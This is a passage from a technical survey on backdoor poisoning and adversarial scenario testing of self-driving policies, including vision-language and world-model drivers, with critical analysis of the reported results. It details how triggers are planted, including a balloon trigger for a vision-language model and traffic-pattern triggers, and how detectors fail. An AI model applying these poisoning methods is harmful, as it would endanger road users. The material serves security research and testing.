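| Red square | 839 | 96.5% |
| Fixed noise pattern | 837 | 80.4% |

When Kalra and colleagues marked more than 70 to 80% of the gas frames with a red square, normal driving deteriorated sharply, and at 100% it collapsed. They suspect unstable training. A simpler explanation for the collapse is that, at 100%, the policy had never seen the expert press the gas without a red square.

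Pressing the gas on a straight road does little harm, so timing matters here as it does in attacks on reinforcement-learned agents. The group measured the entropy of the policy's output:

$$\mathcal H=-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$$

Entropy is close to zero when the policy strongly prefers one action. The attacker shows the trigger when entropy is below 0.005 and the preferred action isn't gas. With 100 uses of the red square per drive, random timing lowered the reward from 833 to 795, and entropy-based timing lowered it to −4,732. A few drives with extremely low rewards probably account for most of that average, since the standard error of 1,179 over 100 drives implies a standard deviation of almost 11,800. With the noise pattern, the reward fell from 858 to 577. The paper's conclusion recommends attacking in states of "high uncertainty", the opposite of the method it tested.

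The attacker inserted these triggers digitally during the drive, and the group didn't test a physical object as a substitute.

### Rewards for the wrong action

In reinforcement learning, Kiourti and colleagues poisoned the rewards. They used an actor-critic algorithm, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state. Training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive:

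$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that follows action $a$. Rewarding every action when the trigger is present would raise both $Q$ and $V$, so no action would gain an advantage. TrojDRL therefore gives the attacker's target action a reward of +1 and every other action −1 whenever the trigger is present. If we ignore later rewards and the agent chooses the target action half the time, $V$ is 0 and the target action has an advantage of +1. Both rewards are within the normal range, so neither looks suspicious by itself.

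A weak attacker changes only observations and rewards, so it has to wait until the agent chooses the target action on its own. A strong attacker also controls the agent's actions during training and forces the target action in half of the poisoned steps.

The group tested the attack on six Atari games, with a small square as the trigger. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training steps, or one in 4,000, made the agents take the target action 99 to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The strong attacker's control over the actions added little in Breakout, where agents lost a life after an average of 24 consecutive triggered steps with the strong attacker and 26 with the weak one, compared with 723 for a clean agent.

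An untargeted version of the attack gives a reward of +1 for randomly chosen actions, so all actions seem equally good and the agent acts almost at random when the trigger appears. Kiourti and colleagues didn't test their attacks on driving or on continuous commands such as steering angles, but they expected similar attacks to work there.

### Two passing cars as the trigger

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, used the movements of other cars as the trigger. For example, the ego vehicle suddenly turns left when two cars pass it at the same time. The attack targets offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded drives and their rewards without doing any driving.

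To describe such a pattern precisely, the group used temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when something happens. Let $\mu_i(t,\mathcal R)$ be true if attacker car $i$ is inside region $\mathcal R$ at time $t$. The operator $\mathbf F$ means "at some time in this window" and $\mathbf G$ means "at every time in this window". The framework has three building blocks:

$$\text{Reach}=\mathbf F_{[t_s,t_e]}\,\mu_i,\qquad \text{Avoid}=\mathbf G_{[t_s,t_e]}\,\neg\mu_i,\qquad \text{Stay}=\mathbf G_{[t_s,t_e]}\,\mu_i$$

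The pattern of two passing cars is a formula with two Reach conditions joined by "and", one for each car. Software converts the formula into a score that is positive if the cars satisfy it. In the usual definition, each condition's score is how far its car is inside (positive) or outside (negative) its region, and "and" takes the lower of the two scores. If one car ends up 0.4 m inside its region and the other misses by 20 m, the combined score is −20.

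The attack then runs as follows:

1. The program gives each attacker car a simple driving model, a starting position and a speed, and simulates the drive.
2. If the score is positive, the program keeps the drive. Otherwise it changes the positions and speeds at random and tries again.
3. The attacker adds the successful drives to the training data, replaces the ego vehicle's actions with a sudden left turn or sudden braking, and sets the reward to half of the maximum final reward.

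In the main experiments, 10% of the data was poisoned.

### Training against near misses

This procedure alone produced an agent that also turned left when only one car passed, because its observations were nearly the same as for the full pattern. The group therefore used negative training, adding an equal number of "patch trajectories" in which the cars move similarly without completing the pattern and the ego vehicle acts correctly.

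Without negative training, such movements made the agent fail in 78 to 100% of drives. Negative training reduced the rate to 0 to 13%, no higher than the agent's failure rate in ordinary traffic. However, the test reused the vehicle configurations that had produced the patch trajectories, so the agent might still react to other kinds of near misses.

The selection rule is also unclear. According to the text, a drive becomes a patch trajectory if its score is −15 or lower, which would include a drive with a single passing car if the other car is far enough away. The published pseudocode instead requires every car to miss by that much, which would exclude the case that motivated the method. Using closer near misses, with a threshold of −10, made the trigger less reliable. On the easiest task, failure rates with the trigger fell from 90–100% to 79–91%.

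Negative training couldn't tie the trigger to a particular speed. The backdoor was supposed to activate when cars passed at 60 mph, but it responded to speeds from 25 to 80 mph. This may be because the agent's input describes a single moment, including the distances to surrounding vehicles. Without memory, the policy would react to how the cars are arranged rather than how they moved.

### Results on five agents

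The group tested five offline agents in the MetaDrive simulator. BC is plain behavior cloning, and BC-safe clones only the drives that had few safety violations. BCQ limits the agent to actions similar to the recorded ones, CoptiDICE regularizes its value estimates, and CDT is a transformer trained with safety constraints. The table shows how often the poisoned agents failed to reach their destination, without and with the trigger.

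| Agent | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 33 → 90% | 45 → 71% | 35 → 31% |
| BC-safe | 35 → 92% | 48 → 73% | 36 → 71% |
| BCQ | 0 → 69% | 28 → 83% | 37 → 78% |
| CoptiDICE | 0 → 100% | 15 → 100% | 33 → 100% |
| CDT | 15 → 73% | 32 → 69% | 34 → 65% |

CoptiDICE always failed when the trigger was present, while BC on the hard task was unaffected. The paper's summary that failure rates rose "from 0.0% to nearly 100%" fits only CoptiDICE on the easy task. BC-safe's filter didn't help because the poisoned drives were short and so contained few violations. BC and BC-safe don't use rewards, so the attack affected them only through the false actions.

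On the hard task, poisoning also worsened driving when the trigger was absent. BCQ failed in 37% of these drives, compared with none when it was trained on clean data. A developer with a clean agent for comparison would probably notice the difference.

On both the medium and the hard task, the paper reports identical figures for a single passing car and for two cars passing together, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

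Chen and colleagues searched recorded American traffic from 2005 and 2006 for their patterns and found that two cars passed simultaneously in 0.13% of passing events. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each passed 20 times a day, would encounter the pattern about 26 times a day without any attacker, and the resulting accidents might reveal the backdoor.

### A balloon and a vanishing delivery rider

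An attacker can backdoor a vision-language driving model by linking an everyday object to a driving instruction. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) presents BadVLMDriver, which generates poisoned examples using two plain-language instructions, one for inserting the object into driving images and one for rewriting the model's answers. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on a mix of poisoned and normal examples.

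The attack induced sudden acceleration in 92% of cases with a red balloon as the trigger, and its false attack rate on real-world data was 0.3%. Whether that rate is low enough to escape notice depends on how often the model outputs a decision. At one independent decision per second, it would mean about 11 false accelerations per hour.

Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026), in *BadDreamer*, poisoned VaViM, a video world model, which predicts how a scene will develop. They didn't alter any driving instructions or planned paths. VaViM's internal representation of the scene feeds VaVAM, a separately trained planner.

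The group used clips of eight nuScenes frames, four past and four future. In the poisoned clips, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the past frames and left the future frames as recorded, which taught the world model that the rider disappears. They then froze the world model and trained the planner on top of it, using only clean paths.

The table shows how often the predicted future contained no rider, how often the planner failed to yield, and how often both happened in the same clip. In the last three rows, 5% of the training clips were poisoned.

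| World model and object | Rider or object missing | Planner fails to yield | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, yellow rider | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Poisoned model, yellow rider | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Poisoned model, rider in blue | 34.2% | 29.7% | 24.6% |
| Poisoned model, yellow bicycle | 39.9% | 36.8% | 31.4% |

The result for the rider in blue suggests that the model didn't learn that all digitally inserted objects vanish. But the backdoor also affected objects other than its trigger, since both look-alikes caused failures about twice as often as the yellow rider did with the clean model.

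The poisoned model scored slightly better than the clean one on standard measures of video quality and path accuracy, so those checks would not have exposed it. It is unclear how many clips the triggered test used. The appendix lists 28 validation clips for the 5% setting, but percentages such as 92.5 and 86.2 can't come from 28 clips, and most of the reported percentages would fit 80 clips.

These tests were all open-loop. In traffic, a real rider would stay in view while approaching, so the model might keep erasing the rider each time the car replanned. That would make the error more dangerous than one lasting a few frames.

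### How realistic the attacker's access is

| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A published network that the developer downloads | Companies that train their own networks are out of reach |
| Kalra and colleagues | About 2% of the training images | The tested trigger also requires access to the car's camera input |
| Kiourti and colleagues | The training service or the simulator | The developer has to rely on an outsider for one of them |
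| Chen and colleagues | Actions and rewards in 10% of the drives, plus as many patch trajectories | Few outsiders can add whole drives on this scale |
| BadVLMDriver | The fine-tuning of the model | The developer has to use the attacker's version |
| Shuai and colleagues | 5% of the video clips for fine-tuning | The developer has to accept outside clips without close inspection |

Chen and colleagues defend their assumptions by noting that driving datasets, including nuScenes, rely on outside companies for labeling. But workers at those companies mainly mark objects in recorded scenes. The steering and braking commands normally come from the car's own log, and a developer would compute the rewards. A malicious labeler would need far more access than the job usually involves to alter either.

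Tampering with the training software may be more practical. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes TrojanentRL, which hides the attack in the rollout buffer, the part of a reinforcement learning program that stores recent experience. The tampered buffer slightly alters rewards under conditions the attacker chooses. Every agent trained with that buffer inherits the backdoor, even if the developer changes the network's architecture or retrains it.

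An attacker can trigger some planted backdoors with a balloon, which costs almost nothing, or by having two accomplices overtake the car, which they can do legally.

### Detection methods

The six methods below look for backdoors or try to weaken them. None of the tests used a driving policy that receives images.

| Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring images or reducing their colors | Face recognition, by Liu and colleagues | Reducing colors didn't weaken the attack; blurring also harmed normal accuracy |
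| Spectral signatures | Judged unsuitable by Kiourti and colleagues | Needs the training data and correct answers for retraining |
| Activation clustering | Breakout agent, by Kiourti and colleagues | Failed |
| Neural Cleanse | Breakout agents, by Kiourti and colleagues | Found the targeted trigger but not the untargeted one |
| Smoothing the recorded actions | MetaDrive agent, by Chen and colleagues | Braking failures fell from 100% to 21–31%; left-turn failures stayed at 100% |
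| Limiting and adding noise to training gradients | MetaDrive agent, by Chen and colleagues | Failures stayed at 100% |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both look for unusual internal activations. Activation clustering sorts the inputs that lead to the same action into two groups, assuming that the poisoned ones will form their own. The poisoned inputs didn't form their own group when only 0.025% of the data was poisoned, and even at 10% they ended up inside a clean cluster. They separated only when the inputs were sorted into three clusters, and a defender would have no way of knowing to use three.

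For each possible output, Neural Cleanse searches for a small image pattern that makes the network choose that output. It doesn't need the training data. The untargeted attack defeats it because the trigger leads to many different actions. It also has trouble with steering angles and planned paths, since there is no short list of outputs to check. Its search for small image patterns would be unlikely to find a trigger that consists of two passing cars.

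Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a network's mistakes cluster around one answer. In their face-recognition example, the trojaned network's errors pointed mostly to one person, while a clean network's errors were spread almost evenly. The same check on a steering network could look for large errors that mostly go in one direction, but it would help only if the test drives happened to include the trigger.

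Testing with look-alikes seems more promising. BadDreamer's model erased the rider in blue in about a third of the clips, so a developer who checked whether ordinary cyclists remain in the predicted video might have noticed a problem without knowing the trigger. An attacker could respond with negative training, adding clips in which riders in other colors stay visible. Shuai and colleagues didn't test that combination.

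## Other road users whose movements cause the policy to fail

A policy trained on clean data has not learned to treat two cars overtaking together as a signal, but an attacker can search for movements it handles badly, such as a car cutting in, braking or blocking a lane at the wrong moment. The cameras record real movements, so the attack leaves no patch or poster behind, and a second sensor would mostly confirm what the cameras recorded.

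Most work on this problem comes from researchers who want to find failures before they happen in traffic. They search much as an attacker would, but they often accept attacks that damage the hostile car too.

### The search problem

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, start from a recorded scene $S_{log}$. They change the path $\tau_{log}$ of one other vehicle by $\delta$ and solve

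$$\max_\delta\ J(S_{log},\delta;\pi)\quad\text{with}\quad \tau_{log}+\delta\in\mathcal T_{valid}$$

Here $\pi$ is the tested policy, and $J$ measures the danger to the ego vehicle, usually combined with other goals such as realism. The set $\mathcal T_{valid}$ contains the permitted paths. A path has to obey vehicle dynamics; for example, a car can't slide sideways. It should also be plausible, which usually means the car stays on the road and moves roughly as it would with a human driver.

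A crash reveals a weakness in the policy only if a better driver could have avoided it. The formula therefore needs another condition, that the ego vehicle still has at least one collision-free path when the hostile car follows its new path. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 50 km/h and another car pulls into its lane 10 m ahead and blocks it. Full braking at 8 m/s² takes 12 m even with no reaction time, so every policy crashes unless there is room to swerve. If the car pulls out 30 m ahead, a policy that needs a full second to react still stops after 26 m. A search that only counts crashes will select the 10 m version over the 30 m one.

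### Gradients through the other cars' motion

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, optimize the steering and acceleration of up to four hostile cars in CARLA. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and has 80 time steps, which gives 160 numbers per car. The kinematic bicycle model turns these numbers into positions, and the search minimizes

$$\mathcal C=\phi_{ego}+\lambda\,\phi_{adv}+\gamma\,\phi_{road},\qquad \phi_{ego}=\min_i\frac1T\sum_t d(s_t^0,s_t^i)$$

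The term $\phi_{ego}$ is the average distance between the ego vehicle $s^0$ and the closest hostile car $s^i$. The other two terms keep the hostile cars apart and on the road. The search fails if a hostile car leaves the road or hits another hostile car.

The search can use gradients to determine how an early action changes a later distance. If a car accelerates by 1 m/s² for one second, it is 0.5 m farther ahead at the end of that second and 4.5 m farther ahead four seconds later. KING backpropagates gradients through the bicycle model to every earlier action. It ignores how the hostile car's movement changes what the policy senses and so how the ego vehicle reacts. This makes each step faster, and the method also works in simulators that provide no gradients for their camera images.

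With 180 seconds of computing per scene, KING caused a collision in 82.5% of scenes, compared with 75.8% for a version that used the full gradient and 68.3% for the best of five black-box search methods.

KING mainly targeted AIM-BEV, an imitation-learned planner that receives a top-down map with the true positions of all cars, so the planner's crashes can't come from misreading an image. KING was about as successful against TransFuser, a policy that uses a camera and lidar. Both policies often failed to yield when cars at an intersection behaved differently from the traffic in their training data.

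Hanselmann and colleagues then fine-tuned AIM-BEV on 80% of about 300 hostile scenes and kept the rest for testing. They used only scenes that a rule-based expert with access to the simulator's internal data had driven through safely. The table shows how often the planner collided in the held-out scenes and at busy intersections with CARLA's hand-written traffic scenarios.

| Fine-tuning data | Held-out hostile scenes | Hand-written intersections |
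|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary driving | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| Hostile scenes | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

The collision rate without fine-tuning is 100% because the researchers kept only scenes in which the original planner had crashed. Fine-tuning on ordinary driving alone prevented over 40% of those crashes. The hostile cars follow fixed paths once the search has finished, so a planner may avoid them just by driving slightly slower. The intersections are better evidence because nobody had optimized them against this planner. The experiment doesn't show how the fine-tuned planner would perform against a new search aimed at it.

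### Steering a learned traffic model

Searching directly for collisions can produce strange driving. Nie and colleagues describe hostile cars that spin in place or make impossible turns to reach the ego vehicle. Their method, SAGE, instead starts from a network already trained to generate realistic vehicle paths.

SAGE first samples a group of paths for each scene and sorts them into pairs. A path that complies with the map always beats one that doesn't. Among compliant paths, the better one has the higher score for a chosen mix of danger and realism. Fine-tuning then minimizes the following loss for each pair of a preferred path $\tau^w$ and a rejected path $\tau^l$:

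$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^w)}{\pi_{ref}(\tau^w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^l)}{\pi_{ref}(\tau^l)}\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{ref}$ is the original network, $\pi_\theta$ is the fine-tuned one and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. Before fine-tuning, the two networks are identical, so the loss is 0.69. With $\beta=1$, the loss falls to 0.22 if fine-tuning doubles the probability of the preferred path and halves that of the rejected one.

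Nie and colleagues fine-tune two copies of the network, one mainly for danger and one mainly for realism. They then average the weights of the two copies:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{real}+\lambda\,\theta_{adv}$$

A tester can choose $\lambda$ for each run, from ordinary driving at 0 to aggressive driving at 1, without training a new model. The mixed network proposes several paths, and the program picks the best one for that $\lambda$.

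The group tested SAGE on recorded Waymo traffic in the MetaDrive simulator. The table gives the attack success rate against a car that replays its recorded path and against an agent trained with reinforcement learning, which can react. The last column gives the penalty for crossing lane or road lines in the replay test. The comparison methods are a rule-based attacker and CAT, which generates hostile scenes for adversarial training.

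| Method | Replayed car | Reacting agent | Line-crossing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100% | 65.6% | 7.7 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 9.1 |
| SAGE, realistic | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.9 |
| SAGE, balanced | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.9 |
| SAGE, aggressive | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.1 |

A replayed car never brakes to avoid the attacker, so the first column mainly measures how well an attacker can hit an unresponsive target. Against the reactive agent, SAGE's aggressive setting succeeded about as often as CAT while breaking far fewer road rules. The rule-based attacker still succeeded in two thirds of the scenes, but its penalty for physically implausible motion rose from 5.6 to 113.7.

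The evidence on realism is more mixed than these penalties suggest. SAGE is trained to minimize a realism penalty, which gives it an advantage on that measure. In a separate comparison with recorded driving, the accelerations of SAGE's aggressive cars differed more from those of human drivers than the accelerations of CAT's cars did. Nie and colleagues interpret this as rare but coherent driving. KING scored only 40.9% against the replayed car in their test, but its speeds were about 30 times farther from recorded driving than those of most other methods, so their version of KING may not have worked properly.

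### Maneuvers that break no traffic rule

A real attacker would rather not be in the crash or be blamed for it. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore restrict the attacker's car in their tool, Acero, which searches for maneuvers that make the victim leave its lane or hit someone else. The attacker's car must obey signals and speed limits, stay on the correct side of the road, keep a safe distance, hit nobody, and use no more than 60% of full throttle, braking or steering.

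The search uses seven safety rules for the victim, which Song and colleagues wrote in temporal logic. The collision score is the time to collision minus a threshold $\tau$. If the victim is 20 m behind a car and closing at 5 m/s, the time to collision is 4 seconds. When the victim is following another car, $\tau$ is a human driver's reaction time plus the time the victim needs to stop. A negative score counts as a violation even if no crash follows.

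At each step, Acero tries a range of steering and speed commands for the attacker in CARLA, rewinds the simulation after each one and keeps the command that lowers the victim's score the most. At the next step, it concentrates on commands that move the attacker in the same direction relative to the victim. To rewind, it restarts the scene and replays all earlier commands, because driving software that remembers past camera frames would otherwise behave differently.

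The group tested openpilot 0.8.6 and Autoware, an open-source modular stack, but couldn't test Apollo, another open-source system, because no implementation of it worked with Acero. Openpilot violated a safety rule in 219 of 2,000 tests and Autoware in 122 of 5,000, but their tasks differed, so the rates don't show which is safer. About 250 of the 341 violations ended in a collision, including all 118 of openpilot's car-following failures but only 10 of its 101 lane departures.

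In one maneuver, the attacker brakes in front of openpilot just before a curve and blocks its view of the road for about a second. The attacker then speeds up and turns away, while openpilot continues straight and hits a concrete wall. Song and colleagues argue that a human driver would have seen the curve earlier and remembered it.

In the attack on Autoware, the attacker feinted toward the lane of a stopped police car, then steered away. Autoware had predicted that the attacker would turn right, and it transferred this prediction to the police car. It therefore predicted that the police car would move out of the way, and drove into it.

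The group sorted similar maneuvers together and found 28 kinds of attack. It traced 13 to a blocked view, 10 to perception errors and 5 to Autoware's planning. At least one planning failure came from a setting with a default value of zero, which stopped Autoware from planning to slow down. After the group changed the setting to 3, the same maneuver no longer caused a crash.

Random maneuvers under the same restrictions caused violations in 16 of 700 tests, according to the paper, although its figure of 1.4% would mean 10. The guided search found more than either number. When the group repeated a successful attack with random errors of up to 5% added to the attacker's commands, the attack worked in only about a quarter of attempts. The group concludes that a human driver could carry out such attacks, but a person would also have to match the starting positions and speeds. An attacker who watched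 the victim and adjusted might do better than one who repeated fixed commands, but the experiment didn't test this.

*D4+* (2025) lets the attacker choose its own acceleration and braking over time, whereas an earlier version of its search used fixed attack patterns. The newer search found maneuvers that the earlier one had missed.

### Hostile maneuvers as camera images

AIM-BEV receives positions, but planners such as UniAD need camera images that look like their training data. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, therefore turn hostile maneuvers into video, starting from nuScenes scenes:

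1. The program picks a vehicle that comes close to the ego vehicle. A diffusion model trained on human driving proposes a batch of paths for it.
2. A simulated controller and the bicycle model drive each path, so that the result is physically possible.
3. A score penalizes paths that leave the road or hit anything, including the ego vehicle, and rewards paths that come close to it.
4. The program resamples the best paths, adds noise and lets the diffusion model clean them up. It does this for five rounds and keeps the best path.
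5. A neural renderer draws the views of all six cameras.

A scene took about 14 minutes to produce, and rendering accounted for nearly half of that time. Rendering every candidate path would have been far too slow, so the search uses only positions.

The group tested four planners in open loop on 156 adversarial scenes. They also re-rendered the original scenes to check how much the artificial images alone worsened the planners' performance. The table shows the average share of planned paths that collide within one, two and three seconds.

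| Planner | Real images | Original scenes, rendered | Hostile scenes, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

Rendering alone had little effect, so most of the increase comes from the adversarial cars. Many scenes that caused one planner to fail also caused others to fail. In one scene, a car in the right lane was overtaking, but UniAD predicted that it would turn right, as cars in that lane usually do in the training data.

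The open-loop test can also penalize sensible reactions. The hostile car follows a fixed path, so a planner that slows down for an aggressive overtaker might be scored as colliding with a tailgater that would have braked in real traffic.

### UniAD and VAD in closed loop

In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) let UniAD and VAD drive through 500 recorded Waymo segments in MetaDrive. A flow-matching image generator produces the camera views for each new position of the car.

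Each segment runs twice. The other vehicles first follow their recorded paths while the program records how the tested planner drives. A traffic prediction model then proposes 32 paths for one hostile vehicle, and the program chooses the path with the highest score:

$$\mathrm{Score}(\tau_i)=p_i\,\big(\gamma^{\,t_c-1}\big)^{w_c}\,e^{-w_jJ(\tau_i)}$$

$p_i$ is the path's likelihood under the prediction model, $t_c$ is the time step at which the path would collide with the ego vehicle's recorded path, and $J$ penalizes jerky driving. The constants $w_c$ and $w_j$ weight the factors. In the second run, the hostile vehicle follows the chosen path, and the planner can react to it.

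The table shows the scores without and with the hostile vehicle. All of them run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 0.892 → 0.550 | 0.854 → 0.574 |
| Planning score | 0.721 → 0.430 | 0.674 → 0.446 |
| Route completion | 0.905 → 0.679 | 0.848 → 0.648 |
| Driving score | 0.683 → 0.356 | 0.615 → 0.340 |
| Segments completed | 0.867 → 0.398 | 0.806 → 0.408 |

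Both planners completed about half as many segments as before or fewer, and their driving scores fell by 48% and 45%. They kept to the drivable area no worse than before, so the losses come mainly from collisions and the drives those collisions ended.

Part of the drop may come from the generated images. UniAD's object detection score was 18.5 on generated versions of nuScenes images and 37.9 on the real ones. Geng and colleagues attribute the crashes to the hostile traffic because the planners drive well on generated images when the traffic is normal. But a planner that detects cars poorly may get through normal traffic and still miss a car that cuts in.

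The score also favors crashes that leave little time to react. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $w_c=1$, a collision at step 2 contributes a factor of 0.9, while one at step 20 contributes a factor of 0.14. The prediction model and the penalty on jerky driving keep the movement plausible, but the policy may still be unable to avoid the collision.

### Could the car have escaped?

Critics can dismiss a generated crash as unrealistic or unavoidable. Rules for the hostile car and learned traffic models help make the crash realistic, but showing that the ego vehicle could have avoided it requires checking what else the vehicle could have done.

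| Method | Evidence that the ego vehicle could escape |
|---|---|
| KING | A rule-based expert drives the same scene without a collision |
| Challenger | The ego vehicle's recorded path stays free of collisions |
| SAGE | Its general definition has no escape condition; a test against a reacting agent gives indirect evidence |
| Acero | No direct check, but the attacker has to keep a safe distance |
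| Geng and colleagues | They describe no check |

In KING's scenes with four hostile cars, the tested planner crashed in about 79% and the expert failed in about 20%. If both figures refer to all scenes, roughly three in five scenes contained a planner crash that the expert avoided. These scenes are fairly strong evidence against the planner, but the expert predicts the hostile cars accurately from information that a camera can't provide, so it may start braking before the danger is visible. The expert's failure also doesn't prove that a crash was unavoidable, because a better driver might have escaped.

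Challenger's check uses a different standard. The recorded driver never met the hostile car, so the safe path is to keep driving as if that car weren't there. This proves that a safe path exists, but it excludes every scene in which the driver would have had to brake or swerve, and those scenes test avoidance most directly.

Another response to the objection is to reconstruct the vehicles' paths from real crashes and replace one driver with the tested policy. This makes the movements hard to dismiss as unrealistic, but the crash may still have been unavoidable, for example if a driver met a wrong-way car just after a blind bend. These scenes therefore also need a check that the policy could have avoided the crash. Human crashes also reflect human weaknesses such as fatigue and distraction, so they may not include the situations that confuse a trained network.

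A policy's crash rate is easier to interpret next to that of a reference driver on the same roads. At CARLA's hand-written intersections, AIM-BEV and TransFuser each collided on 17.5% of routes, while the expert, which knows where every car is going, collided on 3.7%. Most of the two policies' crashes there were probably avoidable, at least for a driver with that knowledge.

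## Testing steering networks with transformed images and coverage measures

A wrong steering angle on a single image is usually hard to recognize, unlike a crash. Recorded drives include the human driver's steering angle, but nobody has driven through the scene a tester creates by darkening an image or adding rain. Two good drivers might also steer a few degrees apart in the same place. Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for this difficulty in telling whether an output is correct.

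Two ways around the problem appeared in 2017. One is to run several networks on the same image and look for disagreements. The other is to run one network on an original and an altered image and check whether the outputs are consistent.

### Networks that check one another

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, compared three variants of NVIDIA's DAVE-2, all trained on Udacity's driving recordings. The search starts from an image on which the networks agree. It picks one network $j$ at random and changes the image $x$ to pull that network away from the others by maximizing

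$$\Big(\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]\Big)+\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

$F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s confidence in the answer $c$ that all the networks agreed on. The last term raises the output $f_n$ of a neuron that no test image has activated so far, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight the terms. The formula is written for classifiers. A steering network outputs a number, so the tester must also decide how far apart two angles must be to count as a disagreement.

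To keep the images realistic, the program can only make the whole image brighter or darker, cover one rectangular area, or add small black spots that imitate dirt on the lens. In one example, a network steered left on the original image and right, toward a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

Starting from 2,000 images and changing only the lighting, the search found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 inputs that caused disagreement for the three networks, respectively. Pei and colleagues don't report how many of these were false alarms. A disagreement shows that a network is wrong only if there is one right answer, but a car can often pass an obstacle on either side.

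The method also misses mistakes that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues consider shared mistakes unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. This argument is weaker for three variants of one design trained on the same recordings. Similar networks also make the search harder. With digit classifiers, the search took an average of 257 steps when the training sets differed by 10,000 images and 616 when they differed by 100. When they differed by one image, it found nothing within 1,000 steps.

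### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how much of their code a set of tests runs. This says little about a neural network, because almost any image runs all of the code. Pei and colleagues therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test image activates:

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \exists x\in T,\ out(n,x)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

$N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the set of test images and $t$ is the activation threshold. The published formula uses "for all" images where this one uses "there exists" ($\exists$), but according to the paper's text, a neuron counts as covered if at least one image activates it.

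Ten random driving images ran 100% of the code in each of the three steering networks but activated only 2.5 to 3.9% of the neurons at a threshold of $t=0.75$. The rationale for measuring neuron coverage is that inputs that activate new neurons test new parts of what the network has learned.

The evidence that adding the coverage term helps came from handwritten digits. In three experiments, the term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10 to 14%. It also increased diversity by 7 to 30%, but the group defines diversity as the average pixel difference between the generated images and their originals. That measures how much the images changed, not how many different faults they revealed.

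Full coverage was also easy to reach. Starting from 12 driving images, DeepXplore activated every neuron outside the fully connected layers in 10 to 12 seconds, so a tester who stopped at full coverage would have examined very few road scenes.

### DeepTest's metamorphic relation

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output should change when its input changes in a known way. For example, $\sin(-x)$ must equal $-\sin(x)$, so a tester can check a sine function without knowing any of its correct values. For a steering network, the relation is that rain or a small change in brightness should hardly affect the steering angle.

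Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest on this idea. Requiring identical angles would raise too many false alarms, so they allow a tolerance based on the network's normal error:

$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's steering angle for image $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's angle for the altered image, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images. Angles range from −1 to 1, where 1 means 25 degrees.

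For Chauffeur, one of the networks tested, the mean squared error is 0.06. With $\lambda=5$, the limit on the squared error is $5\times0.06=0.30$, so the largest permitted error is $\sqrt{0.30}\approx0.55$, or 13.7 degrees. Suppose the human steered 0.10. If the network outputs 0.70 in the rain, the squared error is 0.36 and DeepTest reports a violation. If it outputs 0.50, the squared error is 0.16 and the image passes.

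Because the formula compares the network's output on the altered image with the human driver's angle, it doesn't directly measure the effect of the rain. If the output goes from 0.62 on the clear image to 0.66 in the rain, DeepTest reports a violation, although the rain changed the angle by only 1 degree. If the output goes from −0.40 to 0.60, the image passes, although the steering changed by 25 degrees.

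The tolerance is also wider for networks with larger errors. It is 12.5 degrees for Rambo, whose error is 0.05, and 17.7 degrees for Epoch, whose error is 0.10.

### The greedy search

DeepTest can change brightness and contrast, blur the image, shift, scale, shear or rotate it, and add fog or rain. Trying every combination would take too long, so the program looks for combinations that increase neuron coverage, here with a threshold of 0.2:

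1. It takes an image and picks two transformations with random settings. It tries ones that have already worked on this image first.
2. It applies both and runs the network.
3. If coverage has grown, it keeps the new image, remembers the two transformations and adds the image to those waiting for further changes.
4. If coverage hasn't grown, it tries again, and after a set number of failures it moves on to another image.

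The search started with 100 images and generated 254 new ones for Chauffeur's image-processing network, raising coverage from 46% to 88%. The 7,000 images with single transformations reached only 75%. For Epoch, the search raised coverage from 25% to 51% with 221 images, while the 7,000 single-transformation images reached 41%.

The program can transform an image it has already transformed, so distortions accumulate. Some of the higher coverage may come from images that no car's camera would record.

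### What DeepTest counted

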